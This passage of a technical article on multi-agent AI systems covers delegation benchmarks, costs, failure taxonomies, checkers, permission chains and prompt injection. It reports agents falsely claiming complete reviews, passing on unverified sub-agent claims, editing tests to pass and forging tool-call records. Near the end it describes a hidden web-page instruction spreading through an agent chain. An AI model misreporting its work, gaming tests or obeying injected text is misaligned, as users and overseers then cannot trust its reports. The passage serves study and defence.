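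From all 260 combinations, Kim and colleagues derived the rule of thumb that adding agents helps when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurts above that. Such a threshold is plausible, because the more often an agent is right, the more correct answers a discussion can turn into wrong ones. The rule also correctly predicted whether any team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But each combination had only 20 tasks, so the measured success rates have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

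The statistical evidence for the rule is weaker than its 15 correct predictions suggest. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, so they aren't independent. After a correction for this, the single agent's success rate still predicts how well a system does, as expected. But the term that makes extra agents less useful as that rate rises is no longer statistically significant, and the 45% threshold depends on that term. There are also exceptions on both sides of the threshold. On Workbench, groups of peers raised success from a single agent's 62.9% to 66.4%, while on Terminal-Bench, a main agent lowered it from 34.4% to 27.8%. Whether a task divides into independent parts seems to matter at least as much as its difficulty.

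Kim and colleagues also measure how much teams amplify errors, in two ways that give very different numbers. The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and it comes to between 1.1 and 1.3. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks overall and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. The trace-level measure is an estimate, based on the records, of how much extra work the team's coordination failures caused. It is 4.4 for teams with a main agent, 7.8 for peers and 17.2 for independent agents. The last figure does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often. Their design was also weak, since nothing checked one agent's mistake before it went into the answer.

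The full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in success on data held back from fitting (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so measuring messages, overhead and errors adds very little. The full model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the held-back combinations, but these came from the same six benchmarks as the data used to fit it. Its predictions of success rates were much less accurate on a benchmark not used in fitting.

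A side result was that teams mixing strong and weak models did better on BrowseComp-Plus with a weak main agent and strong sub-agents than with the reverse, in all three model families. Anthropic's 2025 research system instead used a strong main agent with weaker sub-agents.

### When a customer takes part

All six benchmarks give an agent a task and leave it to work without a user. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45% rule that October on Sierra's τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The simulated customer reveals information gradually, and in the telephone tasks also operates the device that needs fixing.

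Yang and Shi used a team of three agents, all running on the same model: a main agent that planned and talked to the customer, a second that read and changed the company's database, and a third that gave advice on company policy. The single agent had no token limit. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent wrote in a conversation at the 75th percentile of length. Yang and Shi counted only the tokens that the agents wrote, because a single agent in a pilot run read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. Counting both would mostly have penalised the team for having to read the same instructions several times.

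Over about 7,950 conversations with six models, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and company and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 percentage points lower. The single agent was clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts a gain from using a team, in only two combinations, and the team did worse in those by 13 and 22 points.

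The tie came from GPT-5-nano on the airline tasks, where the single agent scored 42.7% and the team scored 45.3%. When Yang and Shi had a different model play the customer, the team led by 10 points, so the choice of simulated customer can matter as much as the choice between one agent and several.

Some of the losses look too large to come from coordination alone. On the telephone tasks, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 91.3% as a single agent to 10.7% as a team, and the team ran out of tokens in 68% of its conversations. The token limit explains part of the loss, but even without it, in the three combinations tested, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

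The design was also flawed because the main agent never saw the tool descriptions, which only the database agent had. As a result, when the main agent ordered a change, the database agent carried it out exactly as written just 25% of the time. In 13% of the orders, the main agent named a tool that doesn't exist. In a small trial, showing the main agent the descriptions raised the 25% to 72%, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment. Their result is good evidence against applying the 45% rule to every team in every setting, and weaker evidence against using well-built teams for customer service.

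Yang and Shi also point out that chance can make such a rule seem to hold when it doesn't. A team's gain is its score minus the single agent's. Suppose both would succeed on 45% of tasks in the long run, but the single agent happens to score 55% in one test. It then looks stronger, and the team seems to lose 10 points. Over many such tests, teams will seem to lose most where single agents score highest, even if using a team has no effect. To avoid this, Yang and Shi measured each model's ability on the tasks of the other two companies. They could then no longer tell whether gains decline as models improve, because results varied too much from one combination to the next.

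### Too little and too much delegation

In these experiments, the researchers decided in advance that a team would do the work, but in many products the main agent decides for each task whether to use one. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measures how well the agent chooses. The benchmark contains 166 long tasks from settings such as course management, online shops and academic research, each with an ideal plan. The plan includes sub-agents in 89 tasks, and in the other 77 the main agent is efficient enough alone.

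Eight models then each did the tasks twice, once as a single agent and once with the option to call specialised sub-agents, such as one for reading academic literature and one for writing office documents. The table shows how often each model failed to delegate when the plan called for it, and how often it delegated when the plan did not. The last two columns, calculated from the benchmark's scores, show the change in success and cost compared with the same model working alone. The change in success covers the tasks on which the model delegated, and the change in cost covers those it solved. All figures are percentages.

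| Model | Delegated too little | Delegated too much | Change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 50.5 | 16.8 | +29 | −4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7 | 59.7 | +19 | +60 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9 | 50.6 | +5 | +112 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9 | 64.9 | +3 | +47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.8 | 57.1 | +2 | +102 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3 | 29.8 | −15 | +93 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7 | 9.0 | −25 | +66 |
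| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 93.5 | −26 | +165 |

No model was good at both parts of the decision. GPT-5.6 Sol missed few chances to delegate because it delegated almost everything, but it solved fewer tasks at more than twice the cost. Kimi K3 missed half of its chances but gained the most when it did delegate. MiniMax-M3 did worse with sub-agents even though it delegated least of all, but this result rests on only 25 tasks.

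The harness may have favoured some models. Ding and colleagues built their test on Kimi Code, from the company that makes Kimi K3, and a model may delegate better with tools that resemble those in its training. They also used each provider's default reasoning setting, which was medium for GPT-5.6 Sol and maximum for Kimi K3 and both GLM models.

How often a model delegates also depends on the sub-agents it can choose from. With only three general types (a planner, an explorer and a coder), DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 52.8% of the tasks that called for delegation and delegated needlessly on 9.0%. With the specialised types, it missed 16.8% and delegated needlessly on 57.1%. A developer who sees too much or too little delegation can therefore change the list of sub-agents before changing the model.

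Better decisions might not make delegation worthwhile, however. In one test, Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the ideal plan for every task, and it followed nearly all of them. Its success rate was almost the same as when it worked alone, and it cost more than three times as much. It was somewhat faster, needing about 13% fewer critical steps, a count that includes only the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group.

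The individual results also balance out. Across all eight models and 166 tasks, having sub-agents available turned 130 failures into successes and 124 successes into failures. In another 349 cases, the model succeeded both times, but the run with sub-agents cost more and saved no steps. Ding and colleagues count 625 of the 1,328 cases as beneficial in some respect, but in 305 of these the main agent never called a sub-agent. They suggest that the delegation instructions led the model to a better solution on its own. Ordinary variation between two runs of the same model could also produce many such cases.

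When delegation itself helped, it was usually by keeping bulky material out of the main agent's context window (148 cases) or by running subtasks in parallel (129 cases). In 41 of the parallel cases, the work succeeded only because the model divided it. One would expect these two benefits from the theory and the finance results.

### What the extra tokens pay for

Delegation can save tokens in principle, because the harness resends an agent's history at every step and sub-agents have shorter histories. Suppose that researching Alder, Birch and Cedar takes ten steps per company and each step adds 10,000 tokens to the history. If a single agent takes all 30 steps in one window, the harness resends about 4.35 million tokens in total. If three sub-agents take ten steps each, it resends about 1.35 million. The difference in price is smaller, because providers charge less for text they have already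 processed. Ding and colleagues list the discounted price at about a tenth of the normal price for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3.

In practice, teams of agents nearly always use more tokens than a single agent. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, guidance from the time of Claude Opus 4.5, reports that they typically use three to ten times as many on an equivalent task. Each agent needs its own copy of the background, and agents also write messages to coordinate and summarise results at every handoff. The saving in the example disappears if the three sub-agents each look up how the industry defines revenue, or if the main agent has to send a second round of briefs. Anthropic also warns that teams often take longer overall, despite working in parallel, because they do much more work. It considers thoroughness the main benefit of parallel agents.

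How a developer divides work among agents affects how many tokens they use. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents acting as planner, programmer, tester and reviewer on the same software used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. The tester didn't have the programmer's reasons for certain choices, so the agents had to pass information back and forth. Anthropic recommends dividing work by the context it requires. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because the code is already in its context. Research on Asian and European markets can go to two separate agents, since they don't need to exchange information.

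By October 2026 Anthropic was advising many customers to remove sub-agents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) describes large companies in which every team had built its own sub-agent, so the system mirrored the organisation chart. One company had about a dozen specialist agents behind a single customer service, which made replies slow and inconsistent. In other proposed designs, one component classified the request and a fixed series of steps reasoned about it, with a main agent above them. Anthropic found that most of this structure was no longer necessary with newer models.

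An alternative is a single agent that loads instructions and tools only when a task calls for them. Anthropic calls such a package of instructions a skill. If a customer asks for a refund, the agent loads the refund rules and continues the conversation with everything the customer has already said. In comparisons at several companies, a single agent with skills often gave better results than either a team of sub-agents or one agent with all the instructions in its prompt, and often at lower cost and with less delay. Anthropic observed these results in its customers' systems, which may have been poorly designed to begin with, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. But they agree with Yang and Shi's results on customer service, and Anthropic has little commercial reason to recommend a design that uses fewer tokens.

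Anthropic still recommends sub-agents in three situations. The first is when a single agent's results get measurably worse as its context fills up, as with the overloaded reader that is right 58% of the time. The second is when tasks can run in parallel, each in a fresh context window that can be discarded afterwards, as in the finance benchmark. The third is when an agent keeps choosing the wrong tools or has conflicting instructions in its prompt, though Anthropic earlier suggested trying tool search before adding agents if the list of tools is long. Anthropic also still uses sub-agents to check work and to limit what each part of a system may do.

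## Errors in delegated work and how they are caught

A sub-agent that has done the wrong work usually stops normally and returns a fluent report, whereas a broken tool usually returns an error message. A person or program therefore has to check the sub-agent's work for mistakes. *MAESTRO* (2026), which tested multi-agent systems, found that wrong runs often finish without any error that a harness could detect.

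### Where a handoff can fail

The sub-agent that researches Birch can go wrong at several points. The brief may be unclear, for example if it asks about "last year" and Birch's accounting year ends in June. Even if the brief is clear, the sub-agent may misread it and look up profit growth instead of revenue growth. It may also stop after reading the first 40 pages of a long annual report. Recent models can still stop early; Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for developers whose agent ends its turn before the work is done.

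The sub-agent can then misstate its work in its report, for example by writing that the $62 million comes from the annual report when it took the figure from a news article. Finally, the main agent may copy "24%, on strong demand" into its answer without opening the cited page. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that one agent's output becomes another's input, so an unchecked error can pass through the whole chain.

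A user can spot an unclear brief before any work starts, and the main agent can spot a misread subtask if the sub-agent's report answers the wrong question. If a sub-agent reads only half of a document, its report can look exactly like a report on the whole document, and only the record of the sub-agent's tool calls reveals the error.

### Failure categories from 2025

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, published the first systematic list of such failures, with 14 kinds in three categories. They collected about 200 records of seven open-source systems, mostly running on GPT-4o and Claude 3, and named the failures as they found them instead of starting from a theory. At first, three annotators who labelled the same records hardly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 means agreement by chance and 1 perfect agreement). After they rewrote the definitions,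 they scored 0.92 and 0.84 on new records. OpenAI's o1 then labelled the rest.

| Category | Share of failures (%) | Most common kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.8 | Repeating steps (17.1), ignoring the task's requirements (11.0), not knowing when to stop (9.8) |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9 | Acting against one's own reasoning (14.0), not asking when something is unclear (11.7), drifting off the task (7.2) |
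| Verification | 21.3 | Stopping too early (7.8), missing or incomplete checks (6.8), wrong checks (6.7) |

In one recorded run, a supervising agent told a second agent to log in to a phone service with an email address. The second agent had read in the service's documentation that the username was a phone number, but it reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor didn't ask why, and the task failed after repeated attempts. Withholding information like this made up only 1.7% of the failures, and ignoring another agent's message only 0.2%. Many common kinds of failure, such as repeating steps, also occur when an agent works alone, so these percentages don't show how many failures come from delegation.

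Later studies kept the categories but used them differently. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports that the collection grew to 1,642 records, still with 14 kinds of failure. Other researchers wanted to know which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists several such projects, including one that trained a small model on runs in which researchers had planted faults or replayed steps with changes.

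Some failures also fit the list badly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match three failures in group forecasts to the 2025 list. In one, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, which counts as inadequate checking. But a case in which agents drifted towards a middle value had no clear place on the list. *MAESTRO* found that language models judging the same failures disagreed about the causes, which is another reason to treat all such percentages as approximate. It also found that different models fail in characteristic ways, so percentages measured on GPT-4o may not hold for current models.

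### Five reviews and twelve models

None of the 14 kinds covers an agent that misreports its own work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues measured this in September 2026 with a benchmark named OverclaimBench. They define an overclaim as a final report of work that the agent's own record shows it didn't do, such as reading a file it never opened. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's intentions or on whether its conclusions are correct.

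Each of the benchmark's five tasks is a short review of many files. The researchers planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off.

| Task | Files to review | Tokens | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 17,000 | 4 |
| Security of a company's infrastructure | 100 | 54,000 | 1 |
| Decision on releasing a payments service | 221 | 100,000 | 4 |
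| Checking proofs before sign-off | 240 | 381,000 | 3 |
| Planning a software team's next work period | 519 | 133,000 | 3 |

Eight commercial models worked in their own companies' coding products, and four open models worked in Claude Code. The commercial models all had context windows of at least 500,000 tokens, enough to hold all the files in any task. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, for a total of 1,140 runs. The agents were instructed to describe the scope of their review and were not pressured to lie.

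To measure which files the agents had read, Smyth and colleagues identified the lines in each file that appeared in no other file. A file counted as touched if at least one of these lines appeared in the result of a tool call, whether the main agent or a sub-agent made it. Listing a file's name or compiling it was not enough. The rule is lenient, since a single such line is enough even in a file of a thousand lines.

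For runs that missed at least one file, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's final report with the list of untouched files. It classified each report by whether it disclosed the gap, didn't mention it, or falsely claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading. When they had the model repeat each classification eight times, all eight agreed in 91.1% of cases.

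Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% claimed to be complete and 27.5% didn't mention the gap, so 80.4% were misleading. The table shows percentages by model, and its last three columns cover only incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Gap left out | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59.0 | 0.0 | 59.0 |
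| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 51.7 | 13.3 | 65.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 58.3 | 8.3 | 66.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 73.6 | 1.9 | 75.5 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 9.8 | 65.9 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 73.7 | 8.8 | 82.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64.0 | 18.7 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 55.0 | 30.0 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 62.7 | 22.4 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 34.1 | 56.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 57.6 | 37.3 | 94.9 |
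| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56.4 | 39.7 | 96.2 |

In the worst example the researchers give, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but told the user that it had read all of them in full. Omissions can be harder to recognise. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it didn't mention that it hadn't opened 85 of them. The models could always have reported honestly, as Claude Opus 5 did in one run when it told the user that it had read 74 of the proofs line by line and named the largest group it hadn't read.

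Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Unread files explain this difference better than the false claim does, because agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read and only 1.8% of the rest. Agents that told users their review was incomplete missed even more defects, 76.8%, partly because many of them were checking proofs, where the defects were hard to find.

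These rates apply only to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues used a large amount of material and scattered the evidence through it, partly because simpler material didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the tasks by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage. If models report more honestly when they suspect a test, the true rates could be higher.

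Tang and colleagues, cited by Smyth and colleagues, analyzed 20,574 sessions of ordinary use of coding agents and found that false accounts of the agent's own work made up 22.6% of the problems they identified. Newer models may be improving. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

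### What happens when sub-agents do the reading

Many agents in the main experiment chose whether to delegate, so Smyth and colleagues ran a second experiment to measure the effect of delegation. Three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models each did the same five tasks, 20 times with sub-agents forbidden and 20 times with sub-agents required, for a total of 1,200 runs. The prompts were identical except for one instruction about delegation.

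| Result | Sub-agents forbidden | Sub-agents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reviews, out of 600 | 276 | 183 |

With delegation, agents read more, found more defects and produced a third fewer misleading reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, they failed to tell the user so in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The number of incomplete reviews in which they disclosed the gap fell from 66 to 12.

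The increase came mainly from the Claude models, whose share of misleading reports among incomplete reviews rose from 65% to 88%. The GPT models were already above 90%. One possible reason is that an agent working alone has a record of which files it skipped, while a main agent that has assigned every file may have no record that a sub-agent skipped some. The experiment can't confirm this, because it pooled the files that all the agents read and judged only the final review. It doesn't show whether a sub-agent misreported what it had read or the main agent failed to ask.

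Internal reports and early measurements at Anthropic suggested that Claude Opus 5 can pass on sub-agents' claims to users without verifying them. The model's *System Card* (2026) mentions this in describing a review by another model, Claude Mythos 5, which compared a draft of the card with internal discussions before its publication in July. Mythos 5 objected that the draft didn't cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and plans to study such settings in future. The passage gives no figures for how often this happens.

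In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Fable 5 divided the 221 files of the payments service among six sub-agents. Together they read every line, and the final review listed all four planted defects. Fable 5 told the user that it had checked every serious finding against the code.

### Why an agent might overclaim

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for work that looks finished. If a grader sees only the final report, a model that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims to have finished. Reinforcement learning often gives a whole run a single score, so training on a successful run makes everything in it more probable, including any false sentences. On this account, the model has learned to satisfy a faulty measure, a behavior researchers call specification gaming.

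A model may also report unfinished work as finished because of goal misgeneralization, even if the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks are easy enough, the model always does the work it reports, so training can't distinguish a model that aims to finish the work from one that aims to report it as finished. The two behave differently only later, on a harder task, such as one with 519 files.

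Smyth and colleagues didn't test either explanation, but the two suggest different remedies. If graders are at fault, they should see the record of the run as well as the report. If the tasks are at fault, training should include some that are tedious or impossible. OpenAI tried the second remedy after its model o3 made false claims about its own actions, and rewarded models for admitting they couldn't do a task. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in the main experiment were misleading. The change may still have helped, but there is no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison.

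### Four ways to check

Lan and colleagues require sub-agents to cite a source for each claim. The main agent can use these citations to check a report, and it also passes them on to the user. The researchers tested this rule only together with their other instructions, so its separate effect is unknown.

A citation helps to check what a sub-agent's report contains, but not what it leaves out. Page 41 confirms the claim "Revenue rose 24% (2025 report, p. 41)" even if the sub-agent never reached the passage on page 12 about the purchase. No single page can support the statement that Birch made no other purchases, because that depends on having read the company's whole report.

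A program such as a test suite or proof checker can sometimes check the work directly, but it has to test the right thing. Cemri and colleagues describe ChatDev, a system of agents that imitates a software company and has its own reviewers. ChatDev wrote a chess program that accepted illegal moves but passed every review, because the reviewing agent checked little more than whether the code compiled and had comments. A test that tried an illegal move would have found the fault.

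The sub-agent also must not be able to change the test. In its review of Opus 5's training, Anthropic found some runs in which the model edited or deleted tests to pass them. Proof checkers give a stronger guarantee than tests, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem. Neither tests nor proof checkers can determine why Birch grew.

The harness can catch incomplete work by comparing an agent's report with the record of tool calls. It already stores every call, so it can list the files that no agent touched and attach the list to the report. This needs no language model, and it would have exposed the gap in all 622 misleading reviews in the main experiment. The comparison has to include the sub-agents' records, which some products store separately. Smyth and colleagues had to collect these records before measuring anything. They used the comparison only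 for measurement, so it remains unknown whether an agent that receives such a list would finish the work.

A record of tool calls has limits as evidence. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, and an agent can read a defect without recognising it. The record also doesn't cover claims about reasoning. In a puzzle about folding a cube, Opus 5 privately guessed the answer and then told the user that it had compared the lines on the faces, which no tool call could have disproved. Agents may also falsify the record. Smyth and colleagues cite METR, which found clear evidence of forged tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The harness should therefore keep the log where agents can't write to it.

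A second agent can judge work for which no test exists. Cemri and colleagues found that systems with a dedicated checking agent generally failed less, but this is weak evidence because the systems did different tasks. In a more informative experiment, they added a step to ChatDev that checked programs against the goal of the task, in addition to the existing checks of the code, and the success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points. The underlying model stayed the same, so a checker can help considerably if it checks the work against a better criterion.

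Someone also has to read the reports together. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that parts which work as designed can still fail in combination. For example, a checker that sees one report at a time won't notice that the reports on Alder and Cedar cover different accounting years.

### What a checker adds

Suppose a sub-agent is right 80% of the time, and a checker passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 80 are right and the checker passes 72 of them. It also passes 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Of the 78 accepted answers, 72 are right, or about 92%. In general, if p is the share of right answers, a the share of right answers that pass and b the share of wrong answers that pass, then

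P(right, if accepted) = p · a / (p · a + (1 − p) · b)

Checking helps more when a task needs several answers. If the main agent needs five independent answers and uses them unchecked, the probability that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If it uses only accepted answers, the probability rises to (72/78)⁵, or about 67%, so about one in three final results still contains an error.

The checker rejects 22 of the 100 answers, including 8 correct ones, so the main agent has to delegate some of the work again. Getting five accepted answers takes an average of 6.4 attempts, each with its own check.

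A checker's usefulness depends on how much more often it passes right answers than wrong ones. For example, if the odds are 4 to 1 that an answer is right, a checker that passes right answers three times as often as wrong ones raises the odds to 12 to 1 for the answers it passes. A more lenient checker that passes 90% of all answers, whether right or wrong, leaves the odds at 4 to 1. Adding a second checker that is as good as the first and makes independent mistakes raises the odds to 36 to 1 for answers that pass both. At those odds, five accepted answers are all correct about 87% of the time.

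### When the checker is the same model

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a checker built on the same model as the sub-agent may accept the sub-agent's wrong answers. If the checker passes 60% of wrong answers instead of 30%, accepted answers are correct about 86% of the time, and all five answers in a set of five are correct only about 46% of the time.

Repeating a task after a checker rejects the result can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted. If a sub-agent gives the same wrong answer every time and the checker has a 30% chance of accepting it on each attempt, the probability that it is accepted within five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk.

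The proof task in OverclaimBench shows how a shared mistake might arise. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file with a faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form, adding a condition that the standard argument contains but the file did not. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The researchers think the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text. If so, a second copy of the model could easily make the same mistake, because it knows the same argument.

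This is an interpretation of a few reports, not a measurement of how often copies share mistakes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar concern about Anthropic's safety tests. Many of the evaluating models come from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. OverclaimBench also used a Claude model to judge other Claude models, but a program had already determined which files they had missed, so the judge had less room for error.

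A second agent running the same model can still catch errors caused by a crowded context window or an unlucky choice of tokens, because it starts fresh. It is more likely to catch them if it doesn't see the sub-agent's reasoning first. To check the figures for Birch, for example, the main agent could give the second agent only the question and the two annual reports, then compare its answer with the sub-agent's.

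## Permissions, responsibility and stopping delegated work

The brief for the sub-agent on Birch included the line "Read only. At most 15 tool calls." A brief cannot enforce these limits, so the sub-agent can still write files if the harness gives it a tool for doing so. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* distinguishes four layers of control: instructions, permission rules, sandboxes (closed-off areas in which a program runs) and isolation by the operating system. A model can ignore an instruction, while software enforces the other three.

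Limiting a tool is fairly easy, because a developer can list everything it does. The get_revenue tool can only look up one number, whatever company and year it is given. A sub-agent is harder to limit, because its effects depend on which tools it has, how it combines them and what it reads. Permission to read private files and permission to send messages may each be harmless, but an agent with both can send the files to a stranger. If it can also start sub-agents, its permissions may pass to agents that the user doesn't know exist.

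### From the user to the sub-agent

Many agents log in as their user, so a website can't tell the two apart. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate credentials. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a calendar program read a user's flight bookings without the user's password. One credential identifies the user and a second identifies the agent. The user signs a third, which refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do and until when. It can also specify where a website can check whether the user has withdrawn it.

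A permission can describe tasks ("draft a financial report") or resources ("read this folder"). South and colleagues recommend relying on resource permissions, because ordinary software can enforce a rule about a folder without understanding the task. In their proposal, the user describes the limits in plain language, a model turns them into formal rules, and the user checks the rules. They did not determine how reliably models write these rules, and a user may overlook a mistake in a long list.

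At each handoff, the permission should get narrower. If R is the set of allowed actions, C the set of conditions, t the expiry time and K the number of further handoffs allowed, a main agent with the permission (R, C, t, K) may pass on (R′, C′, t′, K′) only if

R′ ⊆ R,  C′ ⊇ C,  t′ ≤ t,  K′ ≤ K − 1

The sub-agent can do no more than the main agent, has to meet at least the same conditions, and loses its permission no later. With K = 0, an agent can't delegate at all. Suppose the user lets the main agent buy company reports:

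| | User to main agent | Main agent to the sub-agent on Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Read and buy reports on Alder, Birch and Cedar | Read and buy reports on Birch |
| Conditions | Approved sellers | Approved sellers, no subscriptions |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. | 3 p.m. |
| Further handoffs | 1 | 0 |
| Spending limit | $60 | $15 |

The spending limit needs an extra rule, because money runs out as agents use it. If the main agent passed its own $60 limit to all three sub-agents, none would have a higher limit than the main agent, but together they could spend $180. The three limits and whatever the main agent keeps must therefore add up to no more than $60. With $15 for each sub-agent, the main agent keeps $15 in reserve. If Birch's report costs $22, the sub-agent has to ask the main agent for another $7, which would leave $8 in reserve.

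The three sub-agents could also draw on one shared balance, which avoids these requests. But then the payment service has to check the balance and deduct the price in a single step. If $20 is left and two sub-agents both check it before either pays $15, they overspend by $10. South and colleagues want the service that stores the card to enforce the limit, since an agent that is given the card number and told to stay within budget may expose the number or overspend.

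### Checking the whole chain

A signed credential doesn't change after the user issues it, although the situation may. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, a framework from Huawei, instead record each delegation in a database and check the whole chain whenever an agent tries to act. For a given document, the set of people and agents who may view it is

V = H ∪ (S ∩ D)

H is the set of people with permission to view the document. S is the set of agents with an active session in the right part of the organisation, and D is the set of agents that someone in H has authorised, directly or through other agents. To view the document, an agent needs both a valid session and authorisation that traces back to someone in H.

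Besides full delegation, they define delegations limited by scope, time, number of handoffs, conditions such as location, or a requirement that several people approve. In their example, a developer, Alice, delegates to a planning agent, which lets one sub-agent read documents and another change code. If a document contains a hidden instruction to publish the code, the reading agent may be deceived, but the system will refuse its attempt to publish anything. However, if the planner orders a code change because of the reading agent's report, the coding agent has every permission it needs to make it.

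Ibrahim and Li proved that no agent gets access without a valid session and chain. They also measured speed on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, so a harness could run one before every tool call. Some checks were much slower, and on the largest data sets the average check took about 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents. The tests involved no working agents. Each organisation must define which permissions count as narrower, and limiting the number of handoffs requires additions to the framework's core rules.

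### Limits in current products

In Claude Code, a developer can define a sub-agent in a file that lists its tools. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives the example of a code reviewer that can read and search files but not change them. Adding a command-line tool to the list would largely undo this restriction, because commands can also change files. If the file lists no tools, the sub-agent inherits most of the main agent's tools, so its permissions stay broad unless the developer restricts them.

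The harness also limits delegation. Anthropic describes a depth limit at which sub-agents lose the tool for starting others, and developers can cap the number of turns a sub-agent takes. Kelly's *Subagent Permissions Are Inherited by Default* lists the default limits in Anthropic's software development kit as three levels and 20 sub-agents at once, with no limit on spending. A cap on turns is a poor substitute for a spending limit, since one turn can cost far more than another.

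According to Anthropic, the kit goes through these checks in order before running a tool: the developer's own programs, rules that forbid an action, rules that require asking first, the permission mode, rules that allow an action, and a request for approval. The permission mode is a general setting. One mode approves every action that reaches this check, another approves file edits, and a third lets a model decide.

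Anthropic warns that if the main agent runs in any of these three modes, all its sub-agents inherit the mode, and a stricter mode in a sub-agent's own file has no effect. For example, a sub-agent set to ask before every edit won't ask if the user has switched off approvals for the main agent. Rules that forbid an action still apply, because the harness checks them first, and a sub-agent still can't use a tool it doesn't have. Forbidding actions or withholding tools is therefore a safer way to restrict a sub-agent than setting a stricter mode.

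South and colleagues warn of prompt fatigue, in which users who see too many approval prompts accept them without reading. In Claude Code, sub-agents other than forks have no tool for asking the user questions, so one that is unsure what the user wants has to guess or return to the main agent.

### Instructions from someone else

A model reads its instructions, the user's request and the contents of web pages in the same context window. Labels separate them, but the model can still mistake a sentence on a web page for an instruction from the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Suppose a page about Birch contains a hidden sentence telling AI systems to leave the purchase out of any summary. A sub-agent that obeys it is using the user's permissions to do what the page's author wants.

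In a chain of agents, the source of such an instruction is harder to trace. The sub-agent might write in its report that "the purchase should not be mentioned". The main agent receives this as the result of its own call, without seeing the original page, and may mistake it for a finding or for the user's wish. If the main agent repeats the sentence in a brief for a third agent, the third agent receives it from an agent with the authority to instruct it. Digital signatures don't solve this, because they can prove which agent sent a message but not where its content came from.

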